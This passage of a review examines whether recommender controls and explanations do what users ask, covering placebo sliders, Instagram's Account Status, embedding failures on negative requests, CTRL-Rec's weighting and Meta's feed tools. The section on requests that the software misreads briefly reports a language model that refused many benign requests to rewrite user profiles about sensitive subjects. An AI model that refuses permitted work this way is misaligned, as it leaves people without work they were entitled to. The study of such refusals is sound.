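The empty explanations did about as well as the detailed ones. They also seem to have affected what people did, since four people served the mother a meal they knew she disliked. These four said they put the algorithm's recommendation above her preferences because they wanted the best result for her.

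With ten people per group, differences such as 10 against 8 are meaningless, and even the larger ones need confirmation. The task took 10 to 15 minutes, and a bad choice had no consequences for the participants. All 30 had a background in IT, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the detailed explanations described calculations that never took place. The experiment can show that detail added little to trust, but it can't show how faithfulness affects trust, because neither kind of explanation was faithful.

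Eiband and colleagues recommend that later experiments compare real explanations with both empty ones and no explanation. Without the empty ones, researchers can't tell whether people trusted the content or were just pleased to get a reason. Ooge, Kato and Verbert made this comparison in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, with 37 adolescents on a mathematics platform. Most of the trust experiments in the previous section did not include empty explanations, so some of the benefits may have come from receiving an explanation, regardless of its content.

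Eiband and colleagues also suggest that a system could show new users an empty explanation until it has enough data for a real one. A true explanation, such as "We don't know your tastes yet, so these are popular posts", would work just as well.

False information can change behaviour outside the laboratory too. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some pairs of users a high compatibility score regardless of their real score. People who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as those who saw a low one, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025).

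### A slider that shuffles the feed

A placebo control may make users feel in control even though it doesn't do what its label says. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider for popularity. For some of them, the slider picked posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. According to Hsu and colleagues, the fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale.

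In interviews, people often took responsibility when the feed did not match their expectations, even when the slider was random. They also found reasons why an unexpected post fitted the setting. A climate reader with a fake "no party politics" filter might similarly see a minister's speech and conclude they had worded the rule badly.

Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues then tested the slider on a larger scale, with 762 adults from a panel designed to represent the US population. Participants browsed a Twitter-like feed for 60 seconds, then rated how satisfied and in control they felt.

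The working slider had seven positions, from the least-liked posts to the most-liked. The fake one shuffled the posts, split them into seven equal sets and showed a different set at each position. Other participants had no slider, and some of them saw posts in random order. A fifth group had a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed.

Average satisfaction hardly differed between groups. The largest gap, between the working slider and a random feed with no control, was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The fake slider had an even smaller effect.

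One reason is that only 64 of the 226 people with the fake slider used it. The researchers estimate that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, with a similarly small effect on satisfaction. But low use can't be the whole reason, because in follow-up studies with 123 Twitter users, about 60% of those who had the fake slider used it, and the effect was still small.

The researchers suggest that even a random slider was useful in the 2018 study, because the feed showed only ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones. In the later study, people could scroll to see more. If this is right, part of the original "placebo" effect came from a real benefit, although it was not the benefit the slider's label promised.

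The design also helps to explain the small effect that remained. It probably didn't come from people enjoying clicking or variety, because neither the swap button nor the random feed raised satisfaction. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied, although in the follow-up studies they did feel more in control. The best remaining explanation is that people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the result accordingly. Hsu and colleagues did not measure expectations, for fear of changing them, so the evidence is indirect.

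A much larger set of experiments also suggests that choice alone does little to make people feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, none of them about feeds. When people chose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, they rarely felt more likely to get the outcome they wanted. But nobody had told them that choosing would help, whereas a slider is labeled with the effect it is supposed to have.

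### When the offer of a filter backfires

Raising expectations can also make people harder to please. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), participants rated posts from a fictional platform. Half could choose to filter out toxic political content, but all participants saw the same posts regardless.

People who could choose whether to turn on the filter were more satisfied with the platform. However, those who turned it on rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who didn't have the option. The researchers suggest that having the choice raised people's expectations, so they examined the posts more critically. Some may also have given harsh ratings to "train" the algorithm.

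The second finding is less certain than the first because the researchers could randomly assign who had the choice to filter, but people decided for themselves whether to do it. Those who filtered may have been more sensitive to hostility in ways that the comparison with "similar" people missed.

Even effective filtering may not solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than did people who saw a mix of positive and negative posts. A climate reader whose filter blocks nearly all party politics may be more annoyed by the one broadcast that gets through than they were by a feed full of them.

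The experiments also show why a company could be tempted to offer a filter that does nothing. In a survey, users would report higher satisfaction with the platform, and the company would learn that they were unhappy with the posts only if it asked about the posts separately.

### Instagram's Account Status

Since 2023, an Instagram transparency tool called Account Status has let people check whether Instagram considers their posts or profile unsuitable to recommend to people who don't follow them. Before that, they had to guess whether Instagram was limiting the reach of their posts without telling them, a suspected practice they called "shadow-banning".

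*‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Carolina Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post about pole dancing. Instagram had apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for hiding posts under their most-used hashtags, which it described as an error. According to the London School of Economics news release *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026), 65% of those surveyed said the Account Status notifications had not improved their experience of Instagram, and 72% said the same of the option to appeal.

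Respondents complained that the tool told them a post could not be recommended without explaining why or how to avoid the problem next time. Instagram flagged posts again after successful appeals, and some people never learned what had happened to theirs. One respondent called the tool "an appeasement strategy". Many had begun to censor themselves without knowing exactly what to avoid.

Instagram's notices were too vague to test or act on, which is a different problem from the one with TikTok's explanations. Instagram's guidelines cover content that "may be sexually explicit or suggestive", so a dancer whose post is flagged can't tell whether to change the clothing, the pose or the hashtag before trying again. The study doesn't show that the notices were false, and Instagram may really have stopped recommending the posts it flagged.

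The study calls this performative transparency, meaning disclosure that serves only to deflect accusations of secrecy and communicates nothing meaningful about how the platform makes decisions. Many surveyed users found the tool unhelpful, which supports the claim that it communicates little, but their answers can't establish that Meta built it to deflect accusations. Meta's stated aim was to empower creators.

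The researcher, Are, also posts about pole dancing, has more than 31,000 followers and openly describes the research as academic activism. The respondents came from a group with a long-running grievance, so the percentages can't be generalized to all Instagram users. The paper does describe one advantage, which is that a single place to check and appeal could save creators work, whereas on TikTok they have to look at each post's statistics.

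### User agency theatre

"User agency theatre" is a useful name for controls and explanations that make people feel in charge without giving them real power over the result. It follows "security theatre", which refers to airport checks and similar measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. The Norwegian Consumer Council calls a similar pattern the "Illusion of Control". Hsu and colleagues give the example of Facebook settings that were supposed to restrict data to "Friends Only", but Facebook still shared the data with apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

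The essay *Teachable Agents for End User Empowerment in Personalized Feed Curation* draws on a review of over 30 years of research to divide agency into three parts: choices that fit a person's preferences and values, the ability to pursue those choices, and a sense of control. Fake controls provide only the last of these, so they will score well on a questionnaire that just asks "Did you feel in control?"

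Designers can accidentally build a control that only appears to work. Bonsai, for example, built a feed for a user who wanted to see people living nearby, although it had no location data. A control can also work and still be of little use. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that TikTok's "Not interested" option was effective but buried in the interface.

*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) reports a study of 161 people in which transparency alone did not give people a sense of agency, and may have made them feel less powerful than seeing only the results did. Adding controls significantly increased their sense of agency, particularly when the controls directly changed the results.

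A fake control may occasionally be defensible. Hsu and colleagues imagine a user with an eating disorder who presses "see more like this" on dieting videos, and a platform that quietly ignores the request. They argue that the user might endorse this on reflection. But the platform could refuse openly and explain why, which would protect the user without teaching them to distrust the button. The researchers think fake feed controls are rarely ethical, partly because many people get their news from social media.

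### Do placebo effects survive repeated use?

The placebo experiments were short. Eiband's participants used the nutrition app once, and Hsu's main study allowed one minute of browsing. Hsu and colleagues list longer use as a question for future research, so the evidence on use over weeks or months is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that a false belief in a system can last. In *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)*, Kosch and colleagues told people that an adaptive AI would help them with word puzzles, although it did nothing. People expected to do better with the AI, and they still expected this after finishing the puzzles. The study covered only a single session, but it shows that some experience with a sham system doesn't necessarily correct the belief that it works. If people also blame their own wording when a control fails, as they did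 in the 2018 study, the failures may not reduce their trust in the software.

People can also overlook large changes in a feed. The essay on teachable feeds reports a study of 24 social media users. Of the six on Instagram, four had no posts from close friends or acquaintances among the first ten in their feed. One realised this only during the study and asked, "How have I only just noticed?"

Other evidence suggests that trust fades over time. Pole dancers had been able to use Account Status since 2023, and many had come to see it as a token gesture. Wu and colleagues conclude from their interviews that controls do not win trust permanently. Hsu and colleagues warn of a "nocebo" effect, in which people who have lost faith in settings benefit less from the ones that work. Their example is people who believe they still see personalised adverts after turning personalisation off.

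Many of the 24 users had also tried controls such as lists of favourite accounts and then given them up. The lists worked but took too much effort to set up and maintain, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

A fake control probably keeps users' trust longer when its failure is harder to notice. Suppose one in five posts in the climate reader's feed is about party politics, and the reader sees 50 posts a day. If a "never show" filter does nothing, about ten political posts will appear on the first day, and the reader will know it failed. A "show less" button is harder to judge because "less" is vague. Suppose the reader would be satisfied with seven political posts or fewer. If posts arrive independently, that will happen by chance on about one day in five, even if the button does nothing. A reader who remembers those days and forgets the others could keep pressing the button for months.

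## Where does an instruction get lost, and how is faithfulness to it measured?

A "show less" button can disappoint the climate reader even if it isn't a placebo, because a request can fail at several steps before it changes the screen. The reader may leave something out of the request. The software may misread the words, gather too few suitable posts, misjudge the ones it has, or give more weight to past clicks. Later clicks can also gradually weaken the request's effect. The reader sees too much politics in every case, but rewording the request helps with only some of these failures.

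Faithfulness to instructions, which some papers call intent fidelity, is the degree to which the feed changes as the user asked. A feed can be unfaithful even if the company is honest and the software works as designed.

### What the user leaves out

A reader who asks for "no party politics" hasn't said whether they want to see a minister's speech about flood defences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "articulation gap": people want feeds of their own, but they don't foresee the choices involved when they describe one.

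The researchers tried to close the gap with an interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which qualities, such as tone, make a post worth reading. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model then turns the conversation into a detailed description of the feed.

The researchers tested the interviewer on 400 people in the United States. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. About half then did the interview, while the others wrote a second description after reading a short list of things to consider, such as what to avoid. The software built a feed from each description, drawing on up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

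Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the other feed. In a 20-post feed, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The written list made no significant difference.

Some of the questions addressed basic gaps in what people had asked for. One person had asked for sports news and got a first feed full of soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues they meant, and they named American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts. Another had asked for news of "my community" without saying where they lived.

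The interview answers may not explain the whole improvement. The model's description set out which kinds of post should get a high, middling or zero score, while a participant's own might be two sentences long. A useful test would have the model expand the participant's first description into the same format without asking any questions. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have recognised the interview feed and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

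An interview can also collect too many preferences. Some participants found the resulting feed "extremely repetitive". One participant who had asked for Star Wars posts got more of them from the first description than from the interview. There were few such posts to choose from, and the extra preferences diluted the one that mattered most.

People often copied the interviewer's suggestions, so some of the preferences in the final description may have formed during the interview. The interview also seems to have made people more demanding, because they rated posts in both feeds lower than the other group did. Comparing raw ratings between the groups would have hidden the benefit.

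### Requests that the software misreads

Many recommenders compare a request with items by turning both into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are about similar things. This works badly for requests to avoid something. "No electronic music" is still a phrase about electronic music, so its embedding is close to those of electronic tracks.

Spotify writes a plain-language summary of each listener's taste and lets listeners add a note. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding requests to the summary. Across eight genres and moods, requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%. Adding "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music. The researchers tested embeddings, not the app, so the results don't show that listeners get the same effect.

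*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in film recommendations. When a user's profile included a request for less of something, an embedding-based ranker moved it up the list, while a language model that read the profile and predicted a rating for each film moved it down.

Training on dislikes can help too. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested what happens when a profile changes from "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror". A model trained only on likes did not consistently recommend less horror, but a version trained on both likes and dislikes did.

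This weakness matters because users often ask to avoid things. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, report that about 57% of commands on a large shopping platform were negative. Their system, RecBot, separates what users want from what they don't, and strict conditions from flexible ones. A condition such as "under $50" is strict because the software can check it directly against an item's details. By this definition, "no party politics" is flexible however firmly the reader means it, because no field in a post records whether the post is about party politics.

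A language model can also refuse a request. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues asked one to rewrite profiles to request more or less of sensitive subjects, drawn from 128 content warnings. They dropped 53 of the warnings because the model refused or badly misread more than a quarter of the requests involving them. The model refused especially often when asked for more of a subject, such as graphic images, probably because of its safety training.

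### Posts that the system never considers

A request can't move a post up the ranking if the system hasn't gathered it. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how far this limits people using recommenders that learn from clicks. In their benchmark, CtrlBench-Rec, software agents click on recommendations to steer the system towards a target, such as a film genre. The benchmark counts how many of the target items the system eventually shows.

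After 200 rounds, the best method had uncovered only about 55% of the target items. This figure combines what all the agents found, so one person clicking alone would probably uncover less. After 20 rounds, the agents had found 19.6% of the war films but only 6.8% of the film noir, a genre with 44 films in the collection.

Items in common genres can be hard to find too. The agents found 6.4% of the collection's 471 romances. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suggest that broad genres have no clear centre, so clicks on them point the recommender in many directions. "Climate research" might have the same problem, since it covers ice, farming and tax.

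Typed requests have an advantage here because the software can search for what the user names. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that looks for new candidates when a user states a new interest. Searching still fails if the supply is too small. A few participants in Popowski and colleagues' study got a blank feed, although the software had up to 20,000 posts to choose from.

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2025) lets the request influence retrieval, the step that gathers the pool of posts. The software can then look for more posts across the whole network instead of only reordering those already gathered. Having a language model judge every post against the request might take billions of judgements each time someone types a request.

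CTRL-Rec avoids this through distillation, which means training a faster model to imitate a slower one. Carroll and colleagues did it with films:

1. A language model wrote a wide variety of requests, from a wish for something short to 1990s horror without zombies.
2. Another language model scored how well randomly chosen films fitted these requests. This produced 220,000 training examples.
3. The researchers trained two embedding models to reproduce the scores. One turns the request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results gives v, the predicted fit.
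4. The system works out the lists for all the films in advance. When somebody types a request, it needs only one new list, which it compares with the stored ones.

Real lists contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the system represents the climate reader's request as (0.8, 0.6), a paper on sea ice as (0.9, 0.3) and a party broadcast as (0.2, −0.1). The paper's predicted fit is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the broadcast's is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.1.

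Because the training examples include requests to avoid things, these embeddings can learn to place the request "no war films" far from war films. For example, a request for the mood of *Her* but without AI returned *Once* and *Lars and the Real Girl*. The faster model also learns any mistakes in the scores it imitates. The researchers tested it mostly on well-known films that were probably in language models' training data, which is easier than judging a post written a minute ago.

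### Knowing which posts fit

Even if a recommender interprets a request correctly and has suitable items, it may fail to identify them. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues tested this with 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each test, they took 100 films, half with the genre or warning, and ranked them before and after adding a sentence to a user's profile.

Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. If a user asks for less of the feature, the chance should fall. The table shows how many percentage points it fell when a language model did the ranking.

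| What the model knew about each film | Less of a genre | Less of what a warning covers |
|---|---|---|
| Title and short description | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Also whether it had the feature | 15.0 | 17.2 |

The model could follow the request but often couldn't identify the films it applied to. For "the dog dies", the chance fell by only 0.1 points, so a viewer who asked to avoid such films would have got almost the same list. The researchers used a small model from 2024. Larger models now contain far more information about films, but information about old films won't help with new posts. If a video has no caption and the ranker can't process the footage, it has little information to rank the video by.

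Giving the model the missing facts shows how much of the failure comes from this step. Testers could check other steps the same way, for example by adding 20 climate papers to the climate reader's pool by hand. If the papers reach the top of the feed, the original pool had too few climate papers. If they get a high predicted fit but stay near the bottom, something else is outweighing the request.

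A scorer may also have all the information it needs but combine it badly. When Popowski and colleagues used one prompt to judge both relevance and quality, posts on excluded topics sometimes scored highly because they met the user's other wishes. For example, a reader who excluded politics but liked wit could have been shown a witty party broadcast. The researchers solved this by removing irrelevant posts first, then rating the rest in a separate step.

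### When past clicks outweigh the request

CTRL-Rec adds the request to the score that the recommender already gives each item:

score = base + w × v

The base score mostly reflects how likely the user is to engage with the item. The predicted fit to the request is v, and w sets how much the request counts. Suppose the climate reader has often argued with politicians. A political post has a base score of 0.9 and a fit of 0.1, while a climate post has a base score of 0.5 and a fit of 0.9.

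| Weight of the request (w) | Political post | Climate post | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Political post |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.86 | Political post |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04 | Climate post |

The order changes when w passes 0.5, but the interface could show the same message above and below that point, "Got it. More climate research, no party politics." The message would be true at 0.4, because the software has stored the request and is using it. At that setting, the climate post has gained 0.36 points and the political post only 0.04, but the reader still sees the political post first.

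Platforms usually choose such weights by testing different values on groups of users. If the company picks the value that keeps people scrolling longest, it may well settle on 0.4. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could easily let users set the weight themselves.

Weights alone cannot guarantee that a user never sees the posts they asked to exclude, because those posts still get scores and will appear once the higher-scoring posts run out. The system also needs a filter to remove them.

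Carroll and colleagues combined ranks, much as Bonsai does, instead of adding the raw scores. This worked better in their experiments, and they suspect the reason is that the two kinds of score are spread so differently. Suppose nearly all base scores lie between 0.01 and 0.05, while fit ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Even with a weight of 0.1, differences in fit can then move the total by up to 0.08, twice as much as differences in the base score. Converting both scores to ranks gives them the same spread, but it also loses the size of the gaps, so a film that barely fits can rank second for fit if only one other film fits better.

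For their study with real users, the researchers set w to 0.995. In the formula as written, that would give engagement and fit to the request almost equal influence. But they also call the calculation an interpolation, which usually means the two weights add up to 1. In that case, fit would get 99.5% of the weight and engagement 0.5%. If a platform published its weight without the exact formula, users couldn't tell how much influence their request had.

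### CTRL-Rec with simulated and real film fans

Carroll and colleagues first tested how much typed requests could change a list of recommendations. They picked random pairs of people from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and tried to make one person's top ten resemble the other's. One method used only filters for genre and decade, while the other added requests written by a language model, which was given the target list and up to three attempts.

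Filters alone closed most of the gap between people with very different tastes. Adding requests cut the remaining distance between their lists' average embeddings by about 30% for pairs whose lists were already similar and by up to about 45% for pairs further apart. These figures show what a well-chosen request can achieve, but a real user has no target list to copy, and the researchers counted only the best attempt.

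They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Participants spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and typed requests, in varying order. The first four rows show average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations were easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Preferences were easy to express | 3.2 | 6.2 |
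| Satisfied with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested". Participants' ratings for expressing their preferences rose by three points, but their ratings for controlling the results rose by only one. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that participants' ability to say what they wanted improved more than their ability to get it.

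The study shows that typed requests can make people feel more in control without putting them off the recommendations. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it doesn't show how many of the films matched what people had typed. Also, the participants were young film enthusiasts who used each version only briefly.

### Later clicks can undo a request

Suppose the platform sets w to 0.6, so the climate post scores 1.04 and ranks above the political post, which scores 0.96. The reader then spends an unpleasant evening arguing under a minister's post, and the base score for similar posts rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The political post now scores 1.05 and returns to the top, even though the request is still in the reader's settings and its weight hasn't changed.

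*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models how this can happen. In the model, people decide deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they stay. The climate reader might open a post about flood defences for good reasons, then spend 40 minutes in the comments. A system that learns from time spent would treat those 40 minutes as strong evidence that the reader wants more of the same.

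One safeguard is to store what users say separately from what they do. Spotify's system does this with listeners' notes, so the model that writes the summary can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones. Fazelnia and colleagues say that conflicts between the two still require explicit policies.

RecBot has rules for conflicts between a user's earlier and later commands. If a new comment is neutral or shows satisfaction, RecBot leaves the stored preferences unchanged. It adds compatible wishes to the list. If a comment contradicts a stored preference, often with a phrase such as "no longer interested in", RecBot replaces only the contradicted part. Under these rules, the climate reader could ask for football without losing the ban on party politics.

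A company can't ignore all later behaviour, because people change their minds without saying so. If the reader starts opening every political post, the software could ask whether the old request still applies.

### What different measures miss

The simplest measure is the share of posts in the feed that the user wanted, which Bonsai's annotators estimated. But that share may be high even if the request had no effect. Suppose two users each have a feed of 50 posts. One asks for more climate posts, and their number rises from 30 to 31. The other asks for more football posts, and their number rises from 2 to 20. The first feed scores 62% and the second 40%, although the request changed the second feed far more. In Spotify's test, 56% of the top tracks were already of the requested kind before anyone asked for more.

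The share of posts in the feed that break a "never" instruction, such as party-political posts that still get through, is a better test of whether the system followed it. But an empty feed has no violations, so a tester also needs to know what the filter removed and how much political content there was before filtering.

Comparing the feed with one built without the instruction, at the same moment and from the same data, shows what the instruction changed. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues measure this change, and found that the embedding-based ranker shifted the feed in the wrong direction. But a change in the right direction can still be too small to notice or far too large. At a weight of 0.4, for example, the climate post's score improves a lot, but the two posts stay in the same order.

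A request can also damage preferences that the user didn't mention. To check for this, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues took the film that each user watched next and ranked it against 49 others that the request should have affected in the same way. Its average position changed by less than one place in three of the four conditions, but fell by 3.4 places in the fourth, when users asked for more of something that the film already had. The researchers conclude that the system largely kept the other preferences. However, it had little accuracy to lose, because the film started at around 20th out of 50 and random guessing would put it at about 25th.

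Persistence is the hardest of these to measure because it takes time. A tester could run two copies of an account for a month, one with the request and one without, give both the same clicks and compare the feeds each day. Comparing the account only with its own first day would confuse the request's effect with changes in the news. The tester would also have to ask the user whether they still wanted what they had requested.

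*SteerEval* doesn't cover persistence, and Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction in a single session. Fazelnia and colleagues regenerated Spotify's summaries after three and seven days and found them very stable, but about 95% of the input was also unchanged. They leave the effect of a real change in taste to future work.

Tang and colleagues tested RecBot for three months on the shopping platform's homepage. Negative feedback became 0.71% less frequent, and the value of sales rose by 1.40%. Those results are good for the business, but they don't show whether RecBot followed users' instructions, because people may also complain less when they have stopped expecting it to.

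The benchmarks *SteerEval* and CtrlBench-Rec let researchers compare systems on the same tasks, which earlier work mostly couldn't do. *SteerEval* uses films, and CtrlBench-Rec uses films and toys, so neither covers a stream of new posts. CtrlBench-Rec also steers by clicks, so it can't test whether a system interprets a sentence correctly. CTRL-Rec and Popowski and colleagues' system also can't handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as "half climate, half football", because they score each post without accounting for how many similar posts are already in the feed.

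### Does editing the list change the feed?

Systems that act on a person's behalf increasingly keep a written memory of what that person wants. *PILOT* proposes measuring their "memory edit fidelity", meaning whether changing a visible entry in this memory reliably changes later rankings and explanations.

Suppose the climate reader's list says "Avoid party politics", and the reader adds "except debates about climate policy". Debates about carbon taxes should return to the feed, while other party politics should stay out. Any label explaining why a debate has appeared should reflect the new wording. A tester could score this by making 100 such edits, with everything else held fixed as in the test of explanations, and counting how many have the intended effect.

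The researchers suggest comparing hidden, readable and editable memories while keeping the ranker's quality the same. They would also plant errors. For example, they could add "dislikes glaciers" to the climate reader's memory and see whether the reader finds and deletes the entry, and whether glaciers then return to the recommendations. They leave this to future studies, so there are no results yet.

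Memory edit fidelity would detect a list that has no effect on the recommendations, but not one that leaves out important influences. A system could respond correctly to every edit and still rank posts mainly by clicks that aren't on the list. At Spotify, the best predictions came from combining the written summary with an embedding of the listener's behaviour, which listeners can't read.

A simple additional test would be to delete every entry on the list and compare the feeds before and after. If 45 of the 50 posts stay the same, the list has little influence on what the reader sees, however accurately the system responds to each edit.

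## What do the large platforms show, and do their controls do what users ask?

Since December 2025, Instagram's Your Algorithm feature has shown people an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations. They can remove a topic, add one, or type what they want to see more or less of. The feature began with Reels, the app's short videos (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June 2026, and a change in one place applies to all three.

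The list partly satisfies the casual users Luria interviewed in 2022, who were curious about what platforms inferred about them. Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) quotes Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram: "We use AI to summarize your interests based on your activity." Lyons added that people can remove an interest if the summary is wrong. But a summary leaves a lot out. "Politics" on the climate reader's list could stand for a year of arguments with ministers or one week of election results, and deleting the word doesn't necessarily delete what the ranking model has learned from that activity.

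Tapping an interest shows examples of matching videos, as Social Media Today reported when the feature launched in the United States. If the climate reader adds "climate research" and the examples are all clips of hurricanes, they can reword the topic at once instead of waiting to see how it changes their feed.

Instagram also labels posts it recommends because of an interest on the list, with wording such as "From Running". Users can tap the label to see related posts or change the preference. Bonsai's users had wanted something similar, although Instagram's label names a topic and not the account, search or pool that supplied the post. Labels on posts also can't show users what was removed when they asked for less of a topic, such as party politics.

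### Requests that run out

On Threads, Meta's rival to X, people used to write joke posts that began "dear algo" and asked for better content. Meta turned the joke into a feature in February 2026. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user types "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, and Threads adjusts the feed for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change in their feed. The feature launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

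Three days suits Meta's examples of a user who wants more posts during a live basketball game and one who wants fewer about a TV show they haven't caught up on. The climate reader would have to repeat "no party politics" about 120 times a year. They would also be telling all their followers each time, which is harmless for a request about politics but not for one asking for fewer posts about gambling or pregnancy. In June 2026 Threads added a private version, Your Algo. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that its requests last one, three or seven days.

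Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, on what happens when users ask to change their feed. Threads may reject a request, most often because the user asked for more of something the app doesn't allow or recommend, or because there isn't enough content yet. If Threads accepts the request, the feed should change within minutes, and the added posts carry a note explaining that the user asked for them.

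Refusing a request for lack of content is better than building a feed anyway, as Bonsai did for "people living nearby" without any location data. A user who gets a refusal knows that rewording won't help, or at least that the shortage isn't their fault.

PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta's launch announcement didn't explain what happens when a request expires, how Threads weighs a request against other signals, or how it handles conflicting requests. Hayes partly answers the first question, saying that if people engage with many of the posts they asked for, that "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them.

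This means that a request to see more of a topic can keep affecting the feed after its three days are up, while a request to see less probably can't. A reader who asks for climate research sees more of it and shows interest by opening some of it. A reader who asks for less politics sees fewer political posts and so has fewer chances to show that they don't want them. When the request expires, the main algorithm may have little more evidence of this reader's dislike of politics than it had before.

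Users can at least check whether a request is still active. Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature* reports that the app's settings list a user's requests and let them remove any they no longer want. A user who sees politics return to the feed on the fourth day can look there before concluding that the app failed to apply the request.

### Facebook's chatbot

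Facebook has asked users for direct feedback for years. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". The negative button records that a person disliked a post but not why.

*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes controls that Facebook introduced on 13 October 2026. Users can edit the topics that the system has inferred they like or type a request into a chatbot. After they press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. A question like this could have prevented the misunderstanding in the Pilot study, where a participant rejected posts in a language they couldn't read and the software recorded a dislike of art and design.

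Meta uses large language models to interpret what people write. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Meta as calling the result "an algorithm you can actually talk to" and saying that recommendations adapt within the same session. A quick response should encourage people to keep giving instructions, since both Pilot's users and those interviewed by Wu and colleagues gained confidence from seeing an immediate effect, but it doesn't show them whether the effect will last.

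Meta published more detail in November. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that the list of topics comes from what each person does in the app, and that a topic the user adds gets extra weight for a limited period. Meta may have a different reason for this, but the extra weight is sensible because a new topic has no clicks behind it, and without a boost its posts might never rank high enough for the user to click on them.

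When a temporary boost ends, though, the user may think the platform has stopped doing what they asked. Suppose the climate reader adds "climate research" and sees ten papers a day for a while. They enjoy the headlines but rarely open a paper, because the headline tells them enough. When the boost ends, the papers drop out of the feed because they got few clicks, even though the topic is still on the reader's list. A line such as "Extra weight until 14 December" beside the topic would explain the change and let the reader renew the boost.

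### What Meta's three apps reveal

The table compares what users of the three apps can see, going by Meta's announcements and reports about them.

| | Instagram: Your Algorithm | Threads: Dear Algo | Facebook: Your Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests the system has inferred | An AI-written summary | None mentioned at launch; settings list the user's own requests | An automatically generated list |
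| How long a request lasts | Not stated | Three days | Added topics get extra weight for a limited period |
| Where posts come from and what filters remove | A general description on a separate page | A general description on a separate page | A general description on a separate page |
| Weight of a request against behaviour | Not stated | Not disclosed at launch | No formula at launch |
| Sign that the request had an effect | A label such as "From Running" | A note on posts the request added | Recommendations change within the session |

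The separate pages are Meta's system cards, such as *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, which give every reader the same general account. If the climate reader asks Threads for glacier research and sees two posts, they can't learn from the page whether Threads found only two or found forty and ranked the rest too low to show.

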